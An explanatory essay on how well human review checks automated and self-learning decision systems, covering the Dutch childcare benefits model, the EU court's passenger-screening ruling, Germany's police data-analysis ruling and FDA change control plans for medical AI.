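A warning light is a mild form of *selective review*, in which people concentrate on the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose a filter picks out 1,000 of the 10,000 benefit claims, containing 120 of the 200 errors. With her original rates, the official would fix 36 errors and create about nine, leaving 173 instead of 238. She would also have ten times as long for each file. If the extra time raised her catch rate to 60%, about 137 errors would remain. But nobody would look at any of the other 80 errors unless the office also checked a random sample.

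Some AI developers already rely heavily on filters to select what people review. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate from Anthropic's published figures that its monitors flag about 100,000 records of internal agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. The value of that human review depends largely on whether the software picks the right 50.

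Feedback seems to help as well. In the Python experiment, participants saw their results after the first three tasks. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before that and 51% afterwards. They didn't check more often after the feedback, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice could account for some of the gain, since there was no group without feedback.

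An employer that plants errors to test its reviewers could give similar feedback by showing them what they missed. But the alertness may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) notes that planted errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones, in which case they overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

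General training in AI seems to help people oversee it less than knowledge of the work itself. Doctors in the first trial followed bad advice despite twenty hours of AI training, although the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Among the programmers, beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the mammogram results suggest the same. An organisation that replaces experienced staff with juniors and an AI system may therefore lose the people best able to check the system.

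Time probably matters too. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But fixing a defect itself takes time, so this doesn't prove that a longer deadline would have helped those who missed one.

None of these experiments varied the reviewer's authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sensibly suggests that overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure staff by how many cases they finish. The recruiters and bankers who deferred to their employers give some reason to think this matters, but the size of the effect is unknown.

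Other proposals rely less on the individual reviewer. In a 2024 article on "institutionalised distrust", Johann Laux starts from the premise that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and calls for institutions that check them. In Crick's summary, competence, information, incentives and organisational capacity determine whether oversight is "substantive or ceremonial". In a benefits office, for example, a separate team could audit a sample of the official's decisions and change her workload if she is missing too much.

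Green would intervene earlier. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This would have forced Detroit's police leaders to defend a system with a 96% error rate before anyone was arrested. The requirement would also delay useful systems, and the public reviewers would need enough expertise to tell good evidence from bad. Unlike the traffic light, neither Laux's nor Green's proposal has a measured effect on errors.

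### Humans who are there for other reasons

Even a reviewer who catches no errors may serve a purpose. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that organisations put people into automated processes for several reasons besides correcting mistakes, including justifying a decision, treating the person affected with dignity, making somebody accountable and slowing the process down.

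An experiment that counts only wrong decisions can miss almost all the benefit of human oversight. Suppose a housing office is about to evict a tenant on the recommendation of software that is almost always right about arrears. A meeting with an official may rarely change the outcome, but it lets the tenant explain what happened and hear the reasons in person. If the official is named, her lawyer has someone to question. A week's wait for the meeting also gives her time to borrow the money.

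*Better Together*, an article on the EU AI Act, similarly links human oversight to fairness, in the sense of accountability and empathy, as well as to correcting bias. Accountability and empathy are good reasons not to remove people from a process purely because they add errors. They are a weaker defence of the policies Green reviewed, many of which present human discretion as a safeguard against an algorithm's mistakes.

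The purposes also call for different people and powers. An official whose job is to listen needs time and tact, but might reasonably have no power to overturn the software's result. An official who is meant to be accountable must be able to change the outcome, since otherwise she is only a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a decision she could not control. If the aim is delay, a compulsory waiting period might work better than an official who can approve the eviction in ten seconds.

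## Self-learning systems in benefit checks, passenger screening and policing

People in most of the experiments could see what the AI had recommended, and often why. Dutch officials who checked childcare benefits in the 2010s had less information, because a self-learning system selected families for them to review and didn't show why it had chosen them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority settles the final amount later. From 2013, its benefits department used a risk classification model trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model scored applications from 0 to 1 for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. It kept learning from new results without anyone rewriting its rules, so it could reinforce its own errors, like the welfare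 office's nightly score in the first section. Until 2018, the factors it used included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials, the human reviewers in the process, received no information about why an application had scored highly. They couldn't see whether a score depended mainly on nationality, and so couldn't object. Nor would they know that a call to the nursery could settle the matter if the cause was a sudden rise in childcare hours.

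The authority could stop payments during an investigation, and for years it read the law as all or nothing. A parent who had received €12,000 and couldn't show that she had paid €300 of her own share might have to repay all of it. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. *When is a decision automated?* links the affair to thousands of families in debt and more than a thousand children in care, although it is hard to know how many of them the authorities would have removed anyway.

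The model caused only part of this harm. Many parents came under suspicion because investigators had targeted their whole childcare agency, and the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families however the authority had selected them. The case is strong evidence about reviewers who aren't told why a model selected someone. It is weaker evidence about self-learning, because a fixed model that used nationality and gave no explanations could have done much the same harm.

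The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry, and the state promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both fines were for how the tax authority had handled personal data, not specifically for giving its reviewers scores without reasons.

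The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had already objected to unexplained alerts in a 2006 ruling against Spain, which one of its judges recalls in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024). Spanish officials had turned away two Algerians, both married to Spanish citizens, only because Germany had entered alerts about them in a shared border database without giving reasons. The court held that Spain should first have checked whether each man was a genuine and serious threat, and that Germany should have made further information available. Unlike the Spanish officials, who could have asked Germany what the alerts meant, a Dutch official had nobody to ask about the score.

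### Criteria that people must fix in advance

The CJEU dealt with self-learning systems directly in a case about air passengers. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send booking data, known as passenger name records (PNR), to a national Passenger Information Unit one to two days before departure. The data include the itinerary, contact and payment details, and baggage. The unit's software compares every passenger with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out unknown terrorists and serious criminals. In *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Janneke Gerards quotes the European Commission's example of such criteria: passengers on a route popular with drug traffickers who paid cash for a last-minute ticket. A member of staff reviews each match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority.

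The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged Belgium's version of the scheme in July 2017. Forget (2025) writes in *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* that neither the association nor the Belgian court that referred the case had raised the use of algorithms. The CJEU raised the issue itself, in questions to EU institutions before the hearing, and later addressed it in its most important statement on self-learning systems.

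In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive but read it narrowly. It held in paragraph 194 that the requirement for "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process "without human intervention or review", in particular the criteria or their weighting.

In paragraph 195, the Court gives opacity as a further reason. If nobody can tell why a program produced a match, the staff member who reviews it has little basis for assessing it, and the bodies that monitor the scheme can't tell whether it is lawful. The passenger may also lose the right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court was particularly concerned about passengers who want to argue that a match was discriminatory.

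Suppose border police stop the same woman on every trip because of a rule about late bookings and cash payments. A reviewer can check whether she paid in cash. Her lawyer can argue that the rule unfairly affects migrants who buy tickets from small travel agencies, and a judge can order the screening unit to drop it. If the match came instead from hundreds of weights that the software adjusted overnight, her lawyer has no such rule to challenge, and the version that flagged her may no longer exist.

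The unit could solve that last problem by storing every version, but a stored version may still be impossible to understand. The Court's two paragraphs somewhat conflate change with opacity, which matters for models that are opaque but never change.

The ban also required little change from the authorities at the time. Kuşkonmaz (2023) notes in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* that the Advocate General, who advises the Court, had observed that the scheme did not involve self-learning systems. The ruling barred such systems before anyone was known to have used them in the scheme, whereas Dutch regulators acted years after the benefits model went into use.

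### Five wrong matches in six

The passenger scheme made plenty of mistakes even without self-learning. The CJEU noted that, in 2018 and 2019, individual review showed at least five out of six matches to be wrong. The Commission figures that Forget reports give an idea of the numbers:

| | 2018 | 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passengers the software matched | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers whose match staff passed on | 0.04% | 0.11% |
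| Matches per million passengers | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Matches staff did not pass on, per million passengers | 2,100 | 4,800 |

Even a match that staff passed on meant only that the passenger deserved a closer look.

High error rates are hard to avoid when the people sought are so rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million passengers are serious offenders, and the software catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one innocent passenger in a thousand. It would produce about 10,000 false matches, or 111 for every correct one. Even if false matches were ten times rarer, 92% of all matches would still be wrong. In Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula criticise the Court for never addressing this problem or indicating how many false matches would make the scheme disproportionate.

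The Court instead relied on human review. It held that the scheme's suitability depends essentially on staff checking the matches properly, and it set out what this involves:

- staff must review every match individually, by non-automated means, and look for discrimination as well as mistakes;
- they must work to clear, objective criteria and pass on a match only if it supports a reasonable suspicion;
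- the unit must document both the automated processing and the review;
- the authorities that receive a match must, where applicable, give the human reviewer's result preference over the software's.

Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court, although the authorities need not show them the criteria at that stage. Once a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them, and the passenger must be able to as well unless state security is at stake.

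This is far more than the Dutch benefits officials had, but the Court left much of the detail to national governments. In an earlier Verfassungsblog post, *A Directive altered beyond recognition* (2022), Thönnes could not find in the judgment the objective criteria that reviewers are supposed to apply. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) criticises the Court for overlooking automation bias. Thönnes and Vavoula add the risk of *selective adherence*, in which reviewers accept a machine's result more readily when it fits their prejudices. An officer who already distrusts travellers from one country may correctly dismiss most false matches but still accept those about travellers from that country.

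There is still a good argument for review here. The previous section's calculation showed that a reviewer of accurate benefit decisions can easily create more errors than she removes. That is hard to do when five matches in six are wrong. A reviewer who dismissed only a quarter of the false matches would reduce the total number of errors even if she also dismissed every true one. But dismissing every true match would be terrible for public safety, because missing a bomber is far worse than searching someone needlessly. A simple count of errors therefore means little here.

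### Whether a frozen model is also barred

Passenger screening software is plainly lawful when officers write the rule about late bookings and cash themselves. It is plainly barred when a model trained on old investigations changes its own weights every night with no human check. Lawyers disagree about whether the same model is lawful once an officer has approved it and engineers have frozen its weights.

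The wording of paragraph 194 favours the frozen model, because it covers systems "capable of modifying" their own criteria, which a frozen model can't do. A frozen model's weights are set before the passenger books a ticket, so in an ordinary sense they are pre-determined. The CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-817/19* (2022), repeats the passage about self-modification but omits the one about opacity. The directive also requires units to review their criteria regularly, so "pre-determined" can't mean that the criteria can never change.

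Paragraph 195 supports the opposite reading, because a frozen neural network can be just as hard to understand as one that changes. Kuşkonmaz reads the ruling as a de facto ban on machine learning wherever it prevents an effective remedy. On this view, it isn't enough for people to choose the inputs, because even if an officer picks the 300 booking details that the model considers, training still determines how the model combines them. Kuşkonmaz also doubts that technical methods for explaining models would automatically satisfy a court, since a mathematical summary of a model may not help a passenger understand why the police stopped her.

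Thönnes says the supposed ban is qualified and warns that security agencies could get round it "if they just use the right AI systems". These might be systems that give adequate reasons for their matches or whose training involves people. Kuşkonmaz also worries that agencies will try this but thinks they would find it difficult. Gerards finds the passage ambiguous and interprets it as allowing machine learning for setting criteria only under very strict conditions. According to another post in Verfassungsblog (2023), the ban applies as long as the output isn't transparent to humans.

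The narrow reading of paragraph 194 is probably right, but it does little to justify using an opaque frozen model. The unit would still have to give its reviewers something to check and explain the criteria to passengers and judges. It could meet those duties with a frozen model that uses eight understandable factors, but probably not with a network of millions of parameters, at least with current methods. The officer's approval in January would be a weak safeguard if she didn't understand the model.

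The words "intervention or review" leave another gap, because the Court didn't explain how thorough a review must be. If the software changed its weights every night and an officer signed a list of the changes each morning, the unit could claim that a human had reviewed them. The Court's reasoning suggests that a signature wouldn't be enough, for much the same reason that the Amsterdam court rejected Uber's symbolic human involvement.

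The ban depends on a word in one directive, so it would not have covered the Dutch benefits model, whose legal basis did not require pre-determined criteria. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) would extend the principle. In *Evolving AI based automation*, they argue that before public authorities use an automated system, they need a legal basis that sets out its capabilities in relative detail. Under such a rule, if a statute allowed a benefits office to score applications on income and childcare hours, the office could not let the software start using nationality.

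### Germany's ruling on police data analysis

Eight months after the passenger ruling, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered self-learning systems under the constitution. The states of Hesse and Hamburg had let their police link separate databases and search across them, as JURIST's *German constitutional court declares police use of automated data analysis unconstitutional* (2023) describes. Hesse used software from the American company Palantir. According to bidt's *Artificial intelligence in court*, this software used only an ordinary algorithm, but the state's statute was broad enough to allow AI, so the Court set its standards as if the police would use AI.

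In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court held that automated analysis of stored data interferes with the right of everyone affected to control their personal data. This interference is additional to that caused by collecting the data, and it occurs even if the police collected the data lawfully. For example, a man who once reported a burglary may find his name in a chart of a suspect's contacts.

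The seriousness of the interference depends partly on the data and partly on the method. Brodowski (2024), in *The German Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 Judgment on Automated Data Analysis*, places the methods on a scale from a simple search through highly complex algorithms to machine learning. The Court considered self-learning systems potentially very intrusive because they can develop their own patterns instead of applying ones that police officers have chosen. They may move so far from their original programming that officials can no longer follow how they reach their results and the state risks losing control of them. The Court cited the CJEU's ruling on this point but did not ban these systems. German police may use them, but only with special procedural safeguards that compensate for the difficulty of tracing their results.

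Legislatures can therefore allow wide-ranging analysis with powerful methods only if they limit its use to cases where there is a sufficiently concrete danger to something especially important, such as a person's life. To let the police act earlier or for lesser reasons, legislatures must narrow the data and the methods in the statute, for instance by excluding self-learning systems. Neither state had narrowed them enough.

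The German Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023) also lets legislatures leave technical details to the administration, but the statute must ensure that officials set the criteria for analysis in general form, document them reliably and publish them in a way the legislature specifies. Data protection commissioners can then check what the police are doing. A system that rewrote its criteria every night could hardly comply, because the published version would be out of date within a day. The duty to publish may therefore restrict self-learning systems more than the passages of the judgment that mention them.

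The Court declared Hamburg's provision void in a case that the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, had helped bring. Hesse could keep using its provision in a restricted form until the end of September 2023, and its parliament replaced the provision that summer. Bavaria gave its police a similar power in 2024, and the same organisation challenged that law in July 2025. The ruling allowed German states to keep the technology and rewrite the statutes governing it, which they have done.

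The passenger ruling has also had a mixed effect. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte relied on it to win two cases before the Wiesbaden Administrative Court in December 2022. Belgium drafted a new law to implement the CJEU's conditions, but Forget thinks the drafters interpreted them very flexibly.

The EU AI Act is less strict. Article 15 allows high-risk systems to keep learning after release, but providers must design them to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning. The provider of a successor to the Dutch model would have to comply from December 2027.

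### Whether oversight needs understanding

The three cases suggest a general argument against relying on oversight of self-learning systems. An overseer needs to understand why a system produced a result, roughly predict what it will do next, and have the time and power to stop it. Opacity makes a system harder to understand, and self-learning makes it harder to predict. A law that requires effective oversight of an opaque, self-learning system might therefore be impossible to comply with.

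Human reviewers do not always need to understand why a system flagged a file. Many tax offices choose some files at random, and a reviewer can check these without any reason to suspect the taxpayer, by comparing the claim with the invoices. A Dutch official could likewise have treated a high score only as a reason to open the file. This is difficult in practice because people read "high risk" as evidence. Mixing randomly chosen files with the flagged ones, without telling reviewers which are which, would probably help.

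An auditor can discover that a model treats groups differently without understanding its inner workings. She can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for nationality and compare the scores. If the applicants without Dutch nationality score higher every time, the model has a problem. This test would miss discrimination through a factor correlated with nationality, such as neighbourhood, unless she tested for that too.

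Knowing that a model is fair on average does little to help a mother challenge the loss of her benefit in court. Galetta and Hofmann say that any kind of human review requires detailed reasons, especially about the information and data used. That seems right when the score supports the decision itself. It is perhaps too strict when the score only selects a file and an official then decides on other evidence, but the person should still be able to find out why officials keep selecting her file.

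### Whether anyone can foresee what a learning system will do

Testing can help an agency predict a model's errors, but it is less reliable when the model keeps learning. Suppose a benefits office tests its model in January and finds that it wrongly flags 2% of honest applicants. If the model is frozen, that figure is a reasonable guide for the next few months. If the model learns every night, it will have changed about 150 times by June, and the rate could still be 2% or could have risen to 6%.

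The office could test each new version on the same set of files before using it, and keep the previous version if the error rate exceeds 3%. Nobody would have to predict how the model will change, because the office would have decided in advance which changes it will accept. Regulators of medical software have developed this idea furthest. But the office would test only what somebody thought to measure. The overall error rate could stay within the limit all year while errors shifted from Dutch applicants to foreign ones. The test files also become outdated, so a model that passes on last year's applications can fail on this year's.

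Freezing a model doesn't guarantee foresight either. Gerards compares training an algorithm to taking a snapshot, which soon loses its value as behaviour and data change. Many systems therefore keep learning, which makes it easy to lose track of how they work. Releasing a new model every three months is a sensible compromise for a benefits office, where fraud patterns change slowly, but it might be a poor one for blocking stolen credit cards, where criminals can change their methods within days.

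Self-learning doesn't directly affect the remaining two conditions, time and the power to stop the system. The Dutch tax authority had as much time as it wanted and could have switched its model off at any time. It kept using the model for years because the people with the power to stop it didn't see, or didn't accept, that they had a reason to. Losing understanding and foresight therefore also weakens the power to stop a system, because people are less able to tell when they should use it.

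### The responsibility gap

*The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm caused by machines that learn in use. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, on the assumption that they could have foreseen and controlled its behaviour. A machine that learns in use may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, so it would be unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias didn't think society could realistically give up such machines.

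The premise about prediction is true of particular results. No one at the Dutch tax authority could have known in 2013 which family would score 0.93 five years later. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out. A driver who closes his eyes on a motorway is responsible for the crash, even though he can't predict which car he will hit. Someone who lets a system rewrite its own criteria without checking the results has also chosen to accept consequences they can't foresee.

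The Dutch case fits this reply well. People, not the model, decided to include nationality as a factor, to show reviewers a score without reasons, and to demand the whole benefit back for small mistakes. It was still hard to hold individuals responsible, because ministers, civil servants, members of parliament and judges had each contributed. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. Any responsibility gap here had more to do with large organisations than with machine learning.

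The law can also impose liability without fault. In many countries, someone who keeps a dangerous animal must pay for the harm it does even if they took every precaution. Legislators could apply the same rule to self-learning systems, so that victims would not have to prove that anyone could have foreseen the harm. Where the law requires fault, as the Chinese Supreme People's Court does for most AI harms, the responsibility gap Matthias describes can leave victims without compensation.

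These replies don't solve the whole problem. A hospital may test a learning system carefully, watch it closely and follow every rule, and the system may still harm a patient in a way no expert had thought possible. Strict liability would then entitle the patient to compensation, but it wouldn't identify anyone who did wrong. That is uncomfortable, but medicine has long had rare, unpredictable side effects, and people have mostly accepted compensation without blame for them.

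### Forbidding, freezing or limiting what nobody understands

Law can constrain a system that nobody fully understands, because it addresses the people who use the system. A passenger unit can obey a ban on self-learning criteria without understanding neural networks. Engineers can freeze a model they can't explain, and a statute can keep health records out of a police database regardless of how the software would have used them. Doctors used aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and regulators could still control who sold it and in what dose.

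If a self-learning system would have produced fewer false matches, banning it means that police stop more innocent travellers. The alternative is often a rule written by people, and Gerards points out that people who draw up risk profiles from experience can be just as prejudiced as a learning system and no easier to understand. A legislature that bans self-learning criteria should therefore also require someone to test the criteria that officers write.

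Limits cost less, but a system can still cause harm within them. A model that may use only income, childcare hours and past repayments can't use nationality directly, yet it could still learn to flag people with irregular wages, many of whom might be migrants.

Applying any of these rules also requires knowing what kind of system an authority has. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* found little public information about how the Dutch passenger system generates and applies its criteria. Kuşkonmaz describes a similar problem with the EU's system for screening travellers who don't need a visa. Three researchers asked EU bodies for details of its risk indicators. Only the border agency Frontex replied, and it denied that the system was AI. Outsiders had no way to check this. A ban on self-learning criteria will achieve little if each authority can decide privately whether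 the ban covers its software.

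## Medical software that changes after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a manufacturer's plan for how a medical AI product may change after approval. The EU's Court of Justice barred self-learning criteria from passenger screening, whereas the FDA allows a model to keep learning if each new version passes tests that the agency has already accepted. People make the important decisions when the FDA authorises the plan and when the manufacturer judges whether a new version has passed, and nobody has to watch every output.

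In the United States, the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before changing the device significantly. That is reasonable for a hip implant, but it discourages a company from retraining a model every few months, even if the new version would find more tumours.

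### A plan that binds the company that wrote it

The FDA proposed *predetermined change control plans* in 2019 and authorised the first in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a manufacturer doesn't need a new application for a change consistent with an approved plan. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require notification if the device doesn't work as intended.

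A plan has three parts, which the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes in detail:

- the *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the company intends to make, how often it expects to make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version;
- the *modification protocol* covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the results a new version must achieve;
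- the *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the testing deals with the risks.

The guidance, which the FDA reissued in August 2025, is only a recommendation, but an authorised plan is binding. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. The plan's protocol should commit the company to withholding any version that fails its tests for reasons the company can't resolve.

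The FDA doesn't check each new version before release. The manufacturer produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it on file, and the agency doesn't intend to review those changes again when the company next applies. The company therefore judges its own test results, though against criteria that an outside body has approved. That is still a stronger check than China's ethics review of driverless vans, where the developer's own committee normally approves the criteria and judges the results.

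### Retraining a tool that reads X-rays

One of the FDA's examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The FDA gives no figures for it, so the figures here are invented.

Suppose the original version catches 88% of misplaced tubes, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it on images from five more hospitals. Under the manufacturer's plan, the new version must catch at least 85%, even at the bottom of the margin of error, and must stay below a fixed rate of false alarms. The test set contains 2,000 X-rays, 200 with misplaced tubes, from three hospitals that supplied no training images. The retrained model catches 184 of the 200, or 92%. Its true rate could plausibly be from 87% to 95%, so it meets the 85% requirement.

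If the test set had contained only 50 misplaced tubes and the model had caught 46, the result would still be 92%, but the plausible range would run from 81% to 97% and the version would fail. A performance floor therefore means little unless the plan also specifies a minimum test size.

An average can also hide a bad result at one hospital. The 184 correct detections might be 97 out of 100 at the first hospital, 67 out of 70 at the second and 20 out of 30 at the third, where the tool would miss a third of misplaced tubes. A separate floor for each hospital would probably reveal this, although 30 cases allow only a rough estimate.

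The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the version before it. If a plan only required each version's detection rate to be no more than two percentage points below the last, five updates could lower the rate from 88% to 78% and still pass every comparison.

Now suppose the manufacturer uses the same images to teach the model to recognise a collapsed lung, and it does this just as accurately. The FDA's answer is that the company needs a new submission, because the plan covered only feeding tubes. Other examples in the guidance draw the line in similar places:

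| Planned or proposed change | New submission? |
| --- | --- |
| A patient monitor gives fewer false alarms and detects emergencies about as well as before, as planned | No |
| The manufacturer wants to advertise that the monitor now predicts emergencies before they begin | Yes |
| Skin lesion software runs on more smartphones whose cameras meet the agreed minimum | No |
| The same software starts using heat-sensing cameras, which the plan didn't mention | Yes |
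| The manufacturer offers the skin software directly to patients | Yes |
| A company retrains ventilator software as planned but judges it against a different standard of correctness | Yes |

The ventilator example is the strictest. The plan included the change, and the new version might well be better, but the company hadn't tested it in the agreed way.

### What one real update had to prove

Fibresolve, a tool that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been through this process. The first version used only CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that adds a new kind of neural network and also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.

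The update had to identify more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80% of those without it. The company also had to show that neither rate was ten or more percentage points lower than the first version's. The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Of the 83 who had the disease, the new version identified 37 and the old one 34. Of the other 217, the new version cleared 191 and the old one 188. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but the company only had to rule out a substantial decline.

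A binding plan can still require very little. A floor of 30% looks low, since a tool could miss two patients in three and still pass. It is easier to defend for an aid that doctors consult before invasive tests, where a correct positive result might spare someone a lung biopsy, than for a screening test used to decide who can go home.

The 300 patients came from records collected between 2005 and 2018. Reusing them allowed a fair comparison between the two versions, but it can't show how well either works with the scanners and patients of 2026. Reusing a test set also gets riskier with each update, because a company that tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest score will be choosing partly on chance.

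### Few plans, and little public evidence of monitoring

The FDA has authorised about 1,600 AI-based devices, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found change control plans for only 43 (5.4%) of 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports these figures in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

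Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices with plans cleared in 2025. Those two figures alone add up to 50, so the studies must be counting differently. Public records don't resolve the discrepancy, because the FDA's database and individual device summaries disagreed for nine of the 34 radiology devices in the second study.

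No authorised device seems to be a clear public example of one that keeps learning by itself in use. The FDA has written that it "will consider" plans for automatic updates, and it suggests that manufacturers set firm boundaries on them. Fibresolve, by contrast, was a frozen model that its developers replaced with another version. So far, this regime has mostly made it easier to release retrained models, and it is largely untested on software that changes every night.

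Monitoring matters even for a frozen model, because new scanners or changes in a hospital's patients can make it less accurate. The FDA expects manufacturers to track safety and performance as they make planned changes. In 2025 it also asked the public for ways to detect and respond to declining performance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Yet the radiology study found no mention in the public summaries of continuous monitoring or of a level of decline that would trigger retraining. Companies may well monitor their devices without publishing the details, but a hospital that relies on the summary can't tell whether anyone would notice if the tool got worse.

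Recalls indicate some of what testing before release misses. Of 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024, 60 were involved in 182 recalls, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. The other 890 devices may work well, but some may have faults that nobody has looked for.

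### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, including many medical devices. Article 15(4) requires providers to guard against *feedback loops*, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

The X-ray tool could easily develop a feedback loop. Suppose it fails to flag a misplaced tube, and the radiologist trusts it and reports the tube as correctly placed, much as doctors in trials followed faulty advice from ChatGPT. If the manufacturer uses such reports as training data, the model learns its own mistake as the right answer, and a test set labelled in the same way would count that mistake as correct. To break the loop, the manufacturer could have other radiologists label a sample of images without seeing the tool's output.

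Article 43(4) is the closest European equivalent of the American plan. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also cover the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes.

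The two regimes differ most in who approves the list of permitted changes. In the US, the FDA reviews every plan. In the EU, an outside assessor examines high-risk medical devices, but providers of most other high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, assess their own. A recruitment vendor could therefore write "the model may adjust the weight of any factor to improve accuracy" into its documentation and start selling the tool without outside approval. An authority could later argue, with good reason, that this was too vague to count as a change determined in advance, but by then the tool might have ranked thousands of applicants.

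Article 72 also requires providers to monitor each system throughout its lifetime. None of these duties applies to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

### Extending the method to general-purpose models

The plan for the X-ray tool works because the tool has a narrow purpose, its errors are measurable, and its developer can say in advance what may change. These conditions are harder to meet with generative AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA notes that such devices can accept open-ended inputs, give variable outputs and perform many subtasks. The agency asked for advice in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it says is not guidance or policy. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than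 500 comments.

The loss of a narrow purpose is the easiest problem to solve, at least in medicine, because the FDA would evaluate the finished product that a patient or doctor uses, not the underlying model. A company could write a plan for an app that helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin, even if the model behind it can also do unrelated tasks. A comparable plan for everything the model does would be impossible, because users keep finding new purposes for it.

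Errors are harder to measure here because there may be several good replies to a patient who describes chest pain, whereas a feeding tube is either in the right place or not. The FDA suggests testing separate abilities, such as recognising emergencies and calculating doses, and comparing the answers with those of a panel of clinicians. Sending every patient to hospital would also count as a failure. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA doesn't explain how manufacturers should work out the requirements that would determine their pass marks. Without those requirements, a plan has no equivalent of the 85% floor.

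The need to describe changes in advance causes the most trouble, because the manufacturer of the medical product often doesn't control the model. If it rents a language model from an AI developer, the developer might update it without knowing what the medical product does. Insisting on a fixed version and advance notice of updates would help, but the manufacturer would still have to switch models when the developer withdrew the old one, and it could hardly have described the replacement in a plan written years earlier.

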